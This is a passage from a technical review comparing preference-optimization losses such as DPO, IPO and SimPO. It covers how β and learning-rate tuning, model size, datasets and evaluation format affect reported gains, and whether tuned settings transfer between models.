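| IPO | pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% | 5.31 |
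| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% | 5.14 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% | 4.96 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the four pairwise losses are within 1.4 points of one another, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.8. ORPO ranks first because of a single run, and its next two best runs averaged only 24.4%. ORPO is behind DPO when each method is scored by the average of its best three runs.

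Comparing these results with the older ones shows which loss functions the wider search helped. The 2024 columns come from Meng and colleagues, and the 2026 columns come from Gorbatovski and colleagues.

| | Mistral 7B, 2024 | Mistral 7B, 2026 | Llama 3 8B, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 22.5% to 24.5% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
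| IPO | 11.8% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 23.1% | 22.0% | 27.7% |

(DPO's range on Mistral follows from two reported facts: every pairwise loss beat Cal-DPO, which scored 22.5%, and IPO scored highest.)

SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 6.4 points to at most 0.6 on Mistral, and from 3.8 to 0.8 on Llama. SimPO itself barely improved on Mistral, but IPO more than doubled its score and went from far behind SimPO to slightly ahead. The Mistral runs in both years used the same pretrained model, datasets and batch size, one epoch, and similar learning rates, but the ranges of β were very different. The 2024 search went no lower than 0.01 for either IPO or DPO. IPO did best at 0.001, and DPO did best at 0.005 on Mistral and 0.003 on Llama.

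Other things changed too, including the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning and the temperature for sampling answers. But it is hard to see why these would add 12.7 points to IPO's score on Mistral and only 1.6 to SimPO's. This is the best available evidence for the first premise, and it concerns a paper that took unusual care over its baselines. More thorough tuning of IPO and DPO within the old range would not have helped, because the best values lay outside it.

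The 2026 search was not perfectly equal either. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO had only seven runs, with a single learning rate and a fixed γ/β of 0.5, while DPO had 18. More runs might have widened SimPO's small lead. On Mistral, SimPO had the larger search, with up to 224 combinations if Gorbatovski and colleagues crossed all its values, compared with 24 for DPO.

### Why the tuned losses end up alike

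At their best settings on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO, IPO and SimPO weight the training pairs in much the same way. This follows from the formulas, but nobody has tested whether it causes the similar scores.

At β = 0.001, IPO's target for Δ is 500 nats. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to its remaining distance from the target, so a pair that has gained 50 nats still has 90% of its initial weight. DPO with β = 0.003 gives the same pair 93%, so the finite target that distinguishes IPO from DPO hardly matters at this setting. SimPO did best with β = 1 and γ = 0.5. For 305-token answers, that β corresponds to 0.0033 on summed log-probabilities, almost exactly DPO's best value.

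The table shows how much of its initial weight a pair keeps as the margin grows. The SimPO values are calculated for two 305-token answers that start with equal log-probabilities.

| Margin gained | DPO, β = 0.003 | IPO, β = 0.001 | SimPO, β = 1, γ = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nats | 93% | 90% | 94% | 1% |
| 150 nats | 78% | 70% | 81% | about 0 |
| 300 nats | 58% | 40% | 61% | about 0 |

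The first three columns differ far less from one another than from DPO at its usual default of β = 0.1. Comparing SimPO at β = 2 with DPO at β = 0.1 therefore mostly compares two weightings of the data, and lowering β in DPO can reproduce SimPO's weighting.

Unlike DPO, SimPO uses no reference policy and averages over tokens. On this model and dataset, these differences have little effect on AlpacaEval 2 scores once β is well tuned.

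### The gaps that remain

SimPO kept a lead on Arena-Hard. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 2.5 points higher than DPO, which is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. On Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3% and IPO 15.9%, a difference much too large to be explained by noise in the test.

Longer answers may partly explain SimPO's lead over IPO on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has no length correction, and Meng and colleagues suspected that it favours long answers. On Mistral, AlpacaEval 2's length correction lowered SimPO's win rate by 0.2 points and raised IPO's by 2.7, as one would expect if SimPO's answers were longer. This evidence is indirect, and SimPO may really be better on technical prompts.

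DPO scored higher than SimPO in mathematics. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and averaged their scores on six tests with checkable answers. The 7B model scored 30.2% with DPO and 28.9% with SimPO, and the 14B model scored 32.8% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO. At 7B, they had up to 264 combinations of settings for SimPO and 24 for DPO, so SimPO's lower score can't be due to fewer tries. But SimPO's best β at both sizes was 20, eight to ten times the value that Meng and colleagues recommend for chat. This was the highest value in the grid, and a still higher one might have closed the gap.

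The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was larger. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 more on Arena-Hard, and every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both tests. If the type of loss had no effect, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places in only 1 of 70 possible arrangements (p = 0.014). The same complete separation appeared on Mistral. With the 3B model, the AlpacaEval 2 gap was only half a point. There was no gap on summaries of Reddit posts, where every loss except ASFT won more than 90% of comparisons.

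Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of loss treats a prompt's average score. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so it doesn't change if both rise by the same amount. A pointwise loss usually does. For ASFT, the derivative with respect to such a shared shift is σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) − 1, where r_w and r_l are the two scores, and this is usually nonzero. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust average scores. If this explanation is right, the harm should be greatest on moderately difficult tasks, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't make much use of the extra capacity on very hard ones.

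A small simulation supports this. Networks with one to eight hidden units learned to rank pairs of numbers, and in some runs half the prompts had a constant added to both numbers. All the losses did equally well without the constant, but when it was added, pointwise losses fell behind at three hidden units and caught up in networks with more than four.

The weak point is deciding which real tasks count as easy, middling or hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues place summarization at one end and the 3B chat model at the other. This ordering fits the results, but it would be easy to choose it after seeing them.

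When β times the score is close to zero, all eight losses produce almost the same update, which raises r_w and lowers r_l equally. The pointwise losses did best at small β, so they should have started training much like DPO. The gap must then come from later in the run, when scores have moved a long way, or from the hyperparameter search. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at 3e-7 on Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest learning rate in the grid. A lower rate might have helped them further, so even this gap could partly reflect tuning. DPO and IPO did best at 1e-6, the highest rate, and may have had room to improve too.

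The results for ORPO and ASFT are for modified versions of these losses. The original versions combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage and have no β. The original ORPO, trained on UltraFeedback from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, reached 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO after separate supervised fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into its own stage, which brought ORPO to 24.1%. In their main experiments, adding a β raised ORPO's score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. ORPO's tie with DPO is therefore evidence that its log-odds score works about as well as DPO's log-ratio, not that the two methods tie as published.

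### Twenty losses at one setting

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many more losses with hardly any tuning. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and the study also tested the trained models on GSM8K.

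DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but not significantly. SimPO came last at 38.2%, and its 11.5-point deficit was the only significant difference from DPO. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

Li finds no significant winners, but the tests are too weak to rule out that several variants are usefully better than DPO. Because there are 19 comparisons, Li applies a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026 to limit false positives. ORPO's gain of 4.1 points (p = 0.013) misses this threshold, though its ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The paper puts the chance of detecting a 1-point effect, or 0.8 standard deviations, at 80%. With five seeds per loss, the usual calculation gives about 20% before the correction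 and 2% after it. To reach 80% after the correction, a variant as noisy as DPO would need a true gain of 7 or 8 points.

The spread between seeds, on which the p-values depend, is also in doubt. Li found that the training software ignored the seed when it ordered the data, and reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss under all five seeds. Yet test scores varied between seeds for all 20, which is hard to reconcile with the identical training losses because the models always chose their most probable next token.

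ORPO's lead may come mostly from the term in its loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, rather than from how it compares answers. In a separate comparison, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4%, about 5 points more than DPO.

SimPO's result is even weaker evidence about the loss. Li states that each variant ran at its published default settings, but the appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5, which is 20 to 25 times as high. Li's settings give a target margin of 5 nats per token, so the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Lu and colleagues had already seen SimPO collapse at β = 0.1 in three-epoch runs.

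### A reversal that depends on the answer format

With the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO. Li describes this as a complete reversal of the ranking with scale. The settings listed for SimPO are the same, so a low β isn't always harmful.

The lead over DPO is 26 of the 1,319 test questions, and it effectively comes from one run of each method because the repeated seeds gave identical results. The lead also depends on how answers are scored. Strict matching accepts a number only in the required format, while flexible extraction looks for a number anywhere in the output. The table shows both scores, and its 1.5B figures predate the seed correction.

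| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7% | 55.6% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With flexible extraction, SimPO is last at 1.5B and second to last at 7B, 4 points behind DPO. Li takes SimPO's high strict score as a sign of good formatting. Another possibility is that the model gives a correctly formatted answer and then keeps writing, so that flexible extraction picks up a later number.

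Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA, which trains only added weights, for the 7B model, so the training method changed along with scale. To separate the two, Li also ran LoRA at 3B and found almost no effect. But two of the three LoRA scores at 3B, 18.04% for supervised fine-tuning and 6.90% for SimPO, match the original full-training scores to the last digit. Such different procedures would be unlikely to produce identical scores, so LoRA may not have been active in those runs.

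The 7B models may also have trained on more data. A 3B run took 12 or 13 minutes and a 7B run took at least five and a half hours, which is over 25 times as long for a model a little more than twice the size. The reversal can't be attributed to scale without a 7B run that trains all the weights for the same number of steps.

### From a few losses to many

The sceptic doubts many published gains over DPO, but the good evidence covers only a few losses. For SimPO and IPO on base models trained with UltraFeedback, searching a wider range of β removed most of the differences on AlpacaEval 2. Other reasonably balanced searches also found small gaps. Ahrabian and colleagues found DPO and SimPO almost level at their best settings. Geng and colleagues tried 32 configurations of each loss, and DPO finished a point ahead.

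Whether the conclusion extends to newer losses depends on how their baselines were chosen, which varies between papers. Tülu 3's sweep used six runs for length-normalized DPO and one for plain DPO. In 2026, Liao and colleagues still listed 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the search range for DPO's β, the same three values as in 2024. Pan and colleagues made a fairer comparison, searching a wider range of β for DPO and using 15 runs for it and 20 for SimPO. By chance alone, the five extra runs would raise SimPO's expected best score by only about 0.13 standard deviations.

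Some papers report that a new loss beats its rivals with less tuning. ξ-DPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, reportedly beats SimPO's best carefully tuned results without an extensive search. Unequal tuning would then favour SimPO, so the usual objection that the new loss was tuned more than its baseline doesn't apply. Differences in training and evaluation could still produce the gain. On Mistral-Instruct, the DPO baseline's score alone varies by up to 6.5 points between papers, more than SimPO's lead over DPO on that model.

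A better DPO baseline would take little compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 3 to 6 hours per configuration on eight A100 GPUs. Adding β = 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 to the old grid, at three learning rates each, would take nine runs, or 27 to 54 hours on a single eight-GPU machine.

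## Whether tuned settings carry over to other models and datasets

Nine extra runs take little compute for a model with 8 billion parameters but a great deal for one with 70 billion, so developers of large models would like to tune on a small model and reuse the result. The best configuration might stay the best on the larger model, the ranking of configurations might hold, or a rule such as "lower the learning rate as models grow" might hold even though the best value changes.

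Here are invented scores for five configurations on a small model and two larger ones.

| Configuration | Small model | Large model X | Large model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 53 | 70 |
| B | 58 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 52 | 51 |
| D | 52 | 51 | 52 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 53 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between the small model and X is 0.9, because only A and B swap places. But B scores far higher than A on X, so reusing A has a regret of (70 − 53) / (70 − 50) = 0.85. The correlation between the small model and Y is 0, yet A is still the best choice on Y, so the regret is 0. Agreement between rankings helps in discarding bad configurations, but it doesn't guarantee a good final choice.

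Regret also doesn't show how much performance is lost by choosing a worse setting. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, β = 0.2 did best on paraphrase detection, but the other values were only slightly worse, so a regret of 1 would mean only a small loss in performance.

### One grid at five sizes

Mahadik and colleagues tested transfer most directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on Dolci, the instruction data from Olmo 3. They then ran plain DPO on 258,622 Dolci pairs for one epoch, or about 2,030 steps at a batch size of 128. They trained each model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Extra runs brought the total to 10 to 18 per model.

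Four of the eleven benchmarks test chat: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating from comparisons with models on Chatbot Arena. The other seven have fixed answers and include GSM8K and IFEval. To combine the scores, Mahadik and colleagues expressed each one in standard deviations from the grid's mean and averaged them. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged the chat answers, and Google's Gemma 4 31B judged them again as a check.

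At 4B parameters, DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 Elo points, and the best configuration scored 295 points higher than the worst. If the 176-point gain is for the best configuration, the worst scored 119 points below the SFT model and would win about a third of comparisons with it.

The table gives the best learning rate and β at each size. "Edge" marks a learning rate at the end of the range tested.

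| Model | All eleven benchmarks | Chat | Fixed-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6 (edge), 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8e-6 (edge), 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6 (edge), 0.01 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7 (edge), 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7 (edge), 0.01 | 4e-6 (edge), 0.01 |
| 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6 (edge), 0.02 |

The learning rate with the best average score across all eleven benchmarks doubles from 0.6B to 1.7B, then falls to a twentieth of the 1.7B value by 14B. The best rate for chat scores drops tenfold between 1.7B and 4B and does not change afterwards. The best rate for fixed-answer scores shows no clear decline. Lowering the rate as models grow therefore fits some of these results but not others from the same runs.

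β looks more stable, since 0.01 gave the best overall average at every size. But 0.01 was also the lowest value in the grid, and both Pan and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues found better values below it on other models. The agreement may only mean that all five models wanted a lower β than any on offer.

### From one size to another

On the chat benchmarks, the shared configurations rank similarly at 0.6B and 1.7B, with a correlation of 0.70, and fairly similarly among the 4B, 8B and 14B models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. All six correlations between a smaller and a larger model are negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. With only nine configurations, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.70 to reach the usual 5% significance level, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one value. When scores are averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the reversal between smaller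 and larger models remains, but most of the agreement among the larger models disappears, with a correlation of −0.02 between 8B and 14B.

The 0.6B results are also shaky because the two judges disagree about them. Their rankings correlate at −0.27 for this model, but at 0.90 or more for every larger one. Given the other two correlations, the Gemma judge's 0.6B ranking could correlate with the Qwen judge's 1.7B ranking at no more than about 0.5. A very small model may produce answers too similar in quality for judges to rank.

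Mahadik and colleagues also applied each model's best shared configuration to the other sizes and measured its regret across all eleven benchmarks. The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same best shared configuration, a learning rate of 4e-6 with β = 0.01. Its regret is 0.997 at 4B, almost the worst possible, but only 0.287 at 8B, so a larger jump in size can do less harm. Regret also depends on the direction of transfer. The 4B model's configuration has a regret of 0.222 at 8B, while the 8B model's has a regret of 0.028 at 4B.

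### A change of software at the same point

The reversal between 1.7B and 4B coincides with a change in training software. Mahadik and colleagues trained the two smaller models with ordinary data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model. They trained the three larger ones with DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits the model across GPUs and normally keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

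Without a higher-precision copy of the weights, rounding can erase small updates. Many programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000001 leaves a weight of 0.02 unchanged. A higher learning rate makes more of the updates large enough to change the weights.

The numerical precision of weight updates can greatly change the best learning rate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* reports DPO sweeps on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with UltraFeedback and β = 0.1. When all the model's blocks were trained, the best rate by training loss was about 1.7e-7 with 32-bit master weights and 5.4e-6 with direct 16-bit updates, 32 times as high.

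If the small Qwen3 runs updated 16-bit weights directly, while the large ones used 32-bit copies, the best learning rate would drop sharply between 1.7B and 4B even if model size had no effect. Mahadik and colleagues list bfloat16 as the training precision for all these runs, but that doesn't show which runs, if any, kept 32-bit copies. Their Llama experiments, which used the same data and the nine shared configurations, offer a partial check.

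| Models compared | Training software | Rank correlation, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B | ordinary for both | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B | ZeRO-3 and ordinary | −0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | ZeRO-3 for both | −0.40 |

The first two rows fit the software explanation but the third doesn't, so the model family probably has its own effect. Within the Llama models, the best learning rate for chat falls as model size increases, from 4e-6 to 2e-6 to 1e-6. However, two of these values are at the edge of the grid, and the 8B model comes from an earlier Llama release.

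Repeating the 1.7B grid with ZeRO-3 would be a simple test, since the original runs at that size took only 315 GPU-hours. Until someone does this, I would treat the reversal as real for these training setups but not as established evidence about model size.

### From one dataset to another

To test the effect of the data, Mahadik and colleagues kept the same SFT models and repeated the nine shared configurations on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The last two columns show the regret, over all eleven benchmarks, from using one dataset's best configuration on the other.

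| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Dolci to UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine configurations on each dataset is the worst on the other. Tülu 3 reports a milder effect at 70B, where the better of two learning rates depended on the data mix.

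Training length may explain much of the reversal in learning rate. An epoch takes 2,031 steps on Dolci and about 469 on UltraFeedback. For the two largest models, the best peak rate times the number of steps is 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback. These models may have needed about the same total change in their weights on both datasets, with a higher rate making up for the shorter run.

This can't explain why the best β rose from 0.01 to 0.04. The match is also much worse at 4B, where the product is about twice as high on Dolci, though that comparison also involves a change from ZeRO-3 to ordinary data parallelism. The best learning rates on UltraFeedback are all at the top of the grid, so the true optimum there could be higher. A run on 60,000 Dolci pairs would separate the effect of dataset size from that of content. Until then, someone who moves a learning rate to a much smaller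 dataset should at least try scaling it up to compensate for the lost steps.

### Why chat and fixed-answer tests disagree

Configurations that score well on one chat benchmark mostly score well on the others. The average correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranges from 0.47 to 0.84 across the Qwen3 sizes, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for pairs of fixed-answer tests. Mahadik and colleagues do not take this as proof that chat benchmarks measure quality better, because their fixed-answer tests cover very different abilities, while the chat tests all depend on the same judge and may share its biases.

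Llama-3.1-8B is one exception. For this model, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo rating correlate with one another at 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval 2 correlates negatively with all three. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval 2 differs because its judge gives a one-token verdict without an explanation. Its correction for answer length could also explain the difference, since a setting that makes answers longer could raise scores on the other tests but not on this one.

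The best learning rate also differs between the two groups of tests. At 8B, the best rate for fixed-answer tests is ten times the best rate for chat. This is probably because five of the seven fixed-answer tests only compare the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made options. A model can still rank these correctly after training has changed it so much that its own long answers get worse. DPO also trains a model to rank given texts, so a higher rate may directly improve this kind of score. This explanation is my reading of the scoring methods, and nobody has tested it by converting the same questions from one format to the other.

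*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also reports a trade-off between win rate and performance on fixed-answer tests. DPO with β = 0.01 had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but its average on the fixed-answer tests was 1.5% lower than that of MMPO, the paper's own method. This is only weak evidence that the trade-off depends on β, because the comparison is between two losses rather than two values of β.

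### Why validation loss picks badly

Validation loss can be computed without a judge or generated answers, but it was a poor guide to the best configuration in tests by Mahadik and colleagues. They computed it on 1,300 held-out Dolci pairs and chose the configuration with the lowest loss at each model size. The average regret was 0.50 on fixed-answer tests, 0.62 on chat and 0.53 on all benchmarks together, no better than a random pick would do if scores were evenly spaced. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

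One problem is that β rescales the loss. Two models with identical margins, +20 nats on the pairs they rank correctly and −20 on the others, can have different losses if the losses are computed with different values of β.

| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Loss with β = 0.01 | Loss with β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.658 | 0.611 |
| 60% | 0.678 | 0.691 |

The models are identical, but the loss is lower for β = 0.04 in the first row and for β = 0.01 in the second. Comparing only runs with the same β removes this problem. Even then, low loss went with good overall scores at 14B, with bad ones at 0.6B, and was at most weakly related to them in between. The share of training pairs ranked correctly also avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on the scale of β. It tracked overall quality almost perfectly at 0.6B and 1.7B, but its correlation with quality was between −0.40 and 0.11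 at the larger sizes. These correlations are imprecise because each β had only a few learning rates.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation for why a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. The loss measures how well the model's log-ratios predict preferences, while the win rate depends on which answers the model writes. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, 60% of raters prefer A, the reference policy writes each half the time, and β = 1. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model writes A 60% of the time. Raising that to 90% increases the loss to 0.98, because the model now implies a much stronger preference than raters have, but it also raises the win rate against the reference policy from 51% to 54%.

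The DPO loss also does not measure how much probability moves to bad answers outside the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that people should select checkpoints by something other than loss, such as win rate.

In an earlier set of trials, Mahadik and colleagues used an automated search to minimize validation loss over much wider ranges. The search chose learning rates from 4.4e-6 to 4.7e-5, well above the best rates for chat at 4B and 14B in the main grid. The chosen models did well on fixed-answer tests, with an average regret of 0.16, but less well on chat, at 0.39. That fits the idea that the loss and the multiple-choice tests reward a similar skill. These trials used different SFT models from the main grid, so the learning rates are not strictly comparable.

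### Rules that hold elsewhere

Supervised fine-tuning seems much more forgiving, even with the same family of models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and Llama models from 1B to 8B on four business datasets. With LoRA, a learning rate of 1e-3 was close to best in every case, and using it throughout raised validation loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case. For a given model, dataset and training method, lower loss also went with higher scores from a judge, with correlations ranging from −0.38 to −0.88.

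Supervised fine-tuning lowers its loss by making good answers more probable, so it is less surprising that lower loss goes with higher quality. The study's design also favored transfer. O'Neill and colleagues gave every run 5,000 examples, so the number of steps did not differ between datasets, and they measured the harm from a poor learning rate in validation loss rather than benchmark scores.

For DPO, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* offers a rule for setting the learning rate within a single model. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. The user trains only the last block at several learning rates, then divides the best one by the number of blocks trained in the full run. The reasoning is that each block lowers the loss by a similar amount per step, so 16 blocks need a sixteenth of the rate to keep the total change the same. When weights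 are updated directly in 16-bit precision, lowering the rate also reduces the number of weights that change at all, so the user divides by the square root of the number of blocks instead.

For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best single-block rate of 2.7e-6 becomes 1.7e-7 for all 16 blocks with 32-bit master weights. The rule also held approximately for length-normalized DPO on OLMo 2 7B. But the paper selects rates by loss, so the rate the rule gives may be a poor one for chat. The rule also doesn't cover moving to another model. Maximal-update parameterization, the best-known method for doing that in pretraining, requires tuning a narrower version of the network first, and a finished checkpoint can't be made narrower.

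Published recipes disagree on how the learning rate should change with model size. Tülu 3 lowered it for its largest model, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports raising it. In *Olmo 3*, the 32B Think model has a slightly lower peak learning rate than the 7B one, but it trained on 200,000 pairs instead of 150,000. With equal batch sizes, its peak rate times its number of steps is 17% higher. When runs differ in length, peak rates can therefore suggest a trend that doesn't hold once the number of steps is taken into account.

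Extrapolating even a clear trend is risky. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that in pretraining, the best learning rate for large models and datasets is higher than predicted by a straight line fitted to small ones on logarithmic axes. A trend across five Qwen3 models that bends at 1.7B is a much weaker basis for extrapolation.

### Tuning the target model for less

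A short run on the target model is often more useful than a full search on another model. After 600 steps on Dolci, about 30% of the way through training, the overall ranking of configurations had a correlation with the final ranking of at least 0.85 for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8B model, and 0.63 for the 14B model. In the 4B runs, the configuration that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end, while the one carried over from the 1.7B model was close to the worst.

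This makes it possible to stop weak configurations early. Training nine configurations for 30% of an epoch and finishing only the best three takes the equivalent of 4.8 full runs instead of nine. That figure excludes evaluations, which accounted for 29% of the GPU-hours in this study.

The right time to stop varies. At step 96, the 1.7B model's chat ranking on UltraFeedback had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but by step 144 the correlation was 0.72. For Llama-3.2-1B, the candidate that eventually won did not take the lead until step 1,400. Keeping several candidates is therefore safer than keeping one.

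These correlations may also overstate how well early stopping works. Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with one random seed and compared each checkpoint with the end of the same run. A seed that happened to raise a run's early score may also have raised its final score. A better test would use early checkpoints from one seed to predict final scores from another.

They also tested whether automated search beats random search. They fitted four interpolating models to the existing runs and had each method search those instead of training more models. Two simulated workers had time for about 16 full runs in total. The most consistent method was conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which uses finished runs to predict a range of likely scores for untried settings. It beat random search on all four interpolations, by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale where random search scored about 1.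 When there was time for only two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search.

CQR's advantage is small, and each simulation is limited by the 10 to 18 configurations it draws on. A budget of 16 full runs is also about the size of the original grids, and with only two settings to tune, random search is unlikely to do badly. Methods that stop weak runs early helped most at 14B, where full runs also take the most compute. ASHA, which drops about half the candidates at each of several checkpoints, gained 0.29 at that size.

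All of this concerns plain DPO. The length-normalized losses put β on a different scale and weight long and short answers differently, so their settings might transfer better or worse. No comparable grid exists for them.

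## How the starting model, the data and the evaluation change the gain

The measured gain from DPO or a rival loss depends on the starting model, the preference pairs and the test, so using good settings on the target model doesn't guarantee the gain a paper reported. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO on the same UltraFeedback answers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 12.7 points for Zephyr's SFT model but by only 3.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

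### Finished and unfinished models

Instruct models have usually had some preference training before release, so they have less left to learn from a general-purpose dataset. At the start of training, however, DPO gives pairs where the model already strongly favours the chosen answer as much weight as any other.

Averages over many tests fit this account. Geng and colleagues trained two Llama models that had already completed post-training on UltraFeedback pairs, after removing answers from any model about as strong as the smaller Llama. DPO raised the average over eight tests from 57.8 to 59.0 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 63.9 to 64.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 6.2 points in their main experiment, though that experiment used different preference pairs and three additional tests. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that DPO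 added 4.2 points to the average of a model based on Llama 2 13B, but 2.8 points to that of a model based on the newer Llama 3 8B, whose reasoning scores fell.

Chat scores show the opposite. The table gives DPO's gain in length-controlled win rate for four pairs of models. The Mistral and Llama 3 rows come from Meng and colleagues, and the other two from Pan and colleagues.

| Model family | Base (supervised fine-tuning only) | Instruct |
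|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.7 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | +12.0 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.4 | +17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.2 | +21.0 |

But the Instruct models were trained on their own answers and the Base models on answers from UltraFeedback, so the comparison mixes the effect of the starting model with the effect of the data. Sun and colleagues separated the two by training each model on both kinds of answer and using the same ranking model, PairRM, to label all the pairs.

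| Starting model | Before DPO | After UltraFeedback's answers | After the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's SFT model (7B) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The unfinished Zephyr model gained more from other models' answers, and the finished Llama model gained more from its own. Phi-2's changes are small enough to be noise. After one round of training on UltraFeedback's answers, though, Zephyr gained more from a second round on its own answers (12.5 points) than from a second round on UltraFeedback's (3.0 points).

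Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model needs varied answers in a first stage, to learn what people prefer, and high-quality answers in a second. A simpler explanation is that a weak model's own answers contain few good examples to learn from. Under either explanation, whether an SFT model has more to gain depends on the preference pairs used.

### Can weaker models teach a stronger one?

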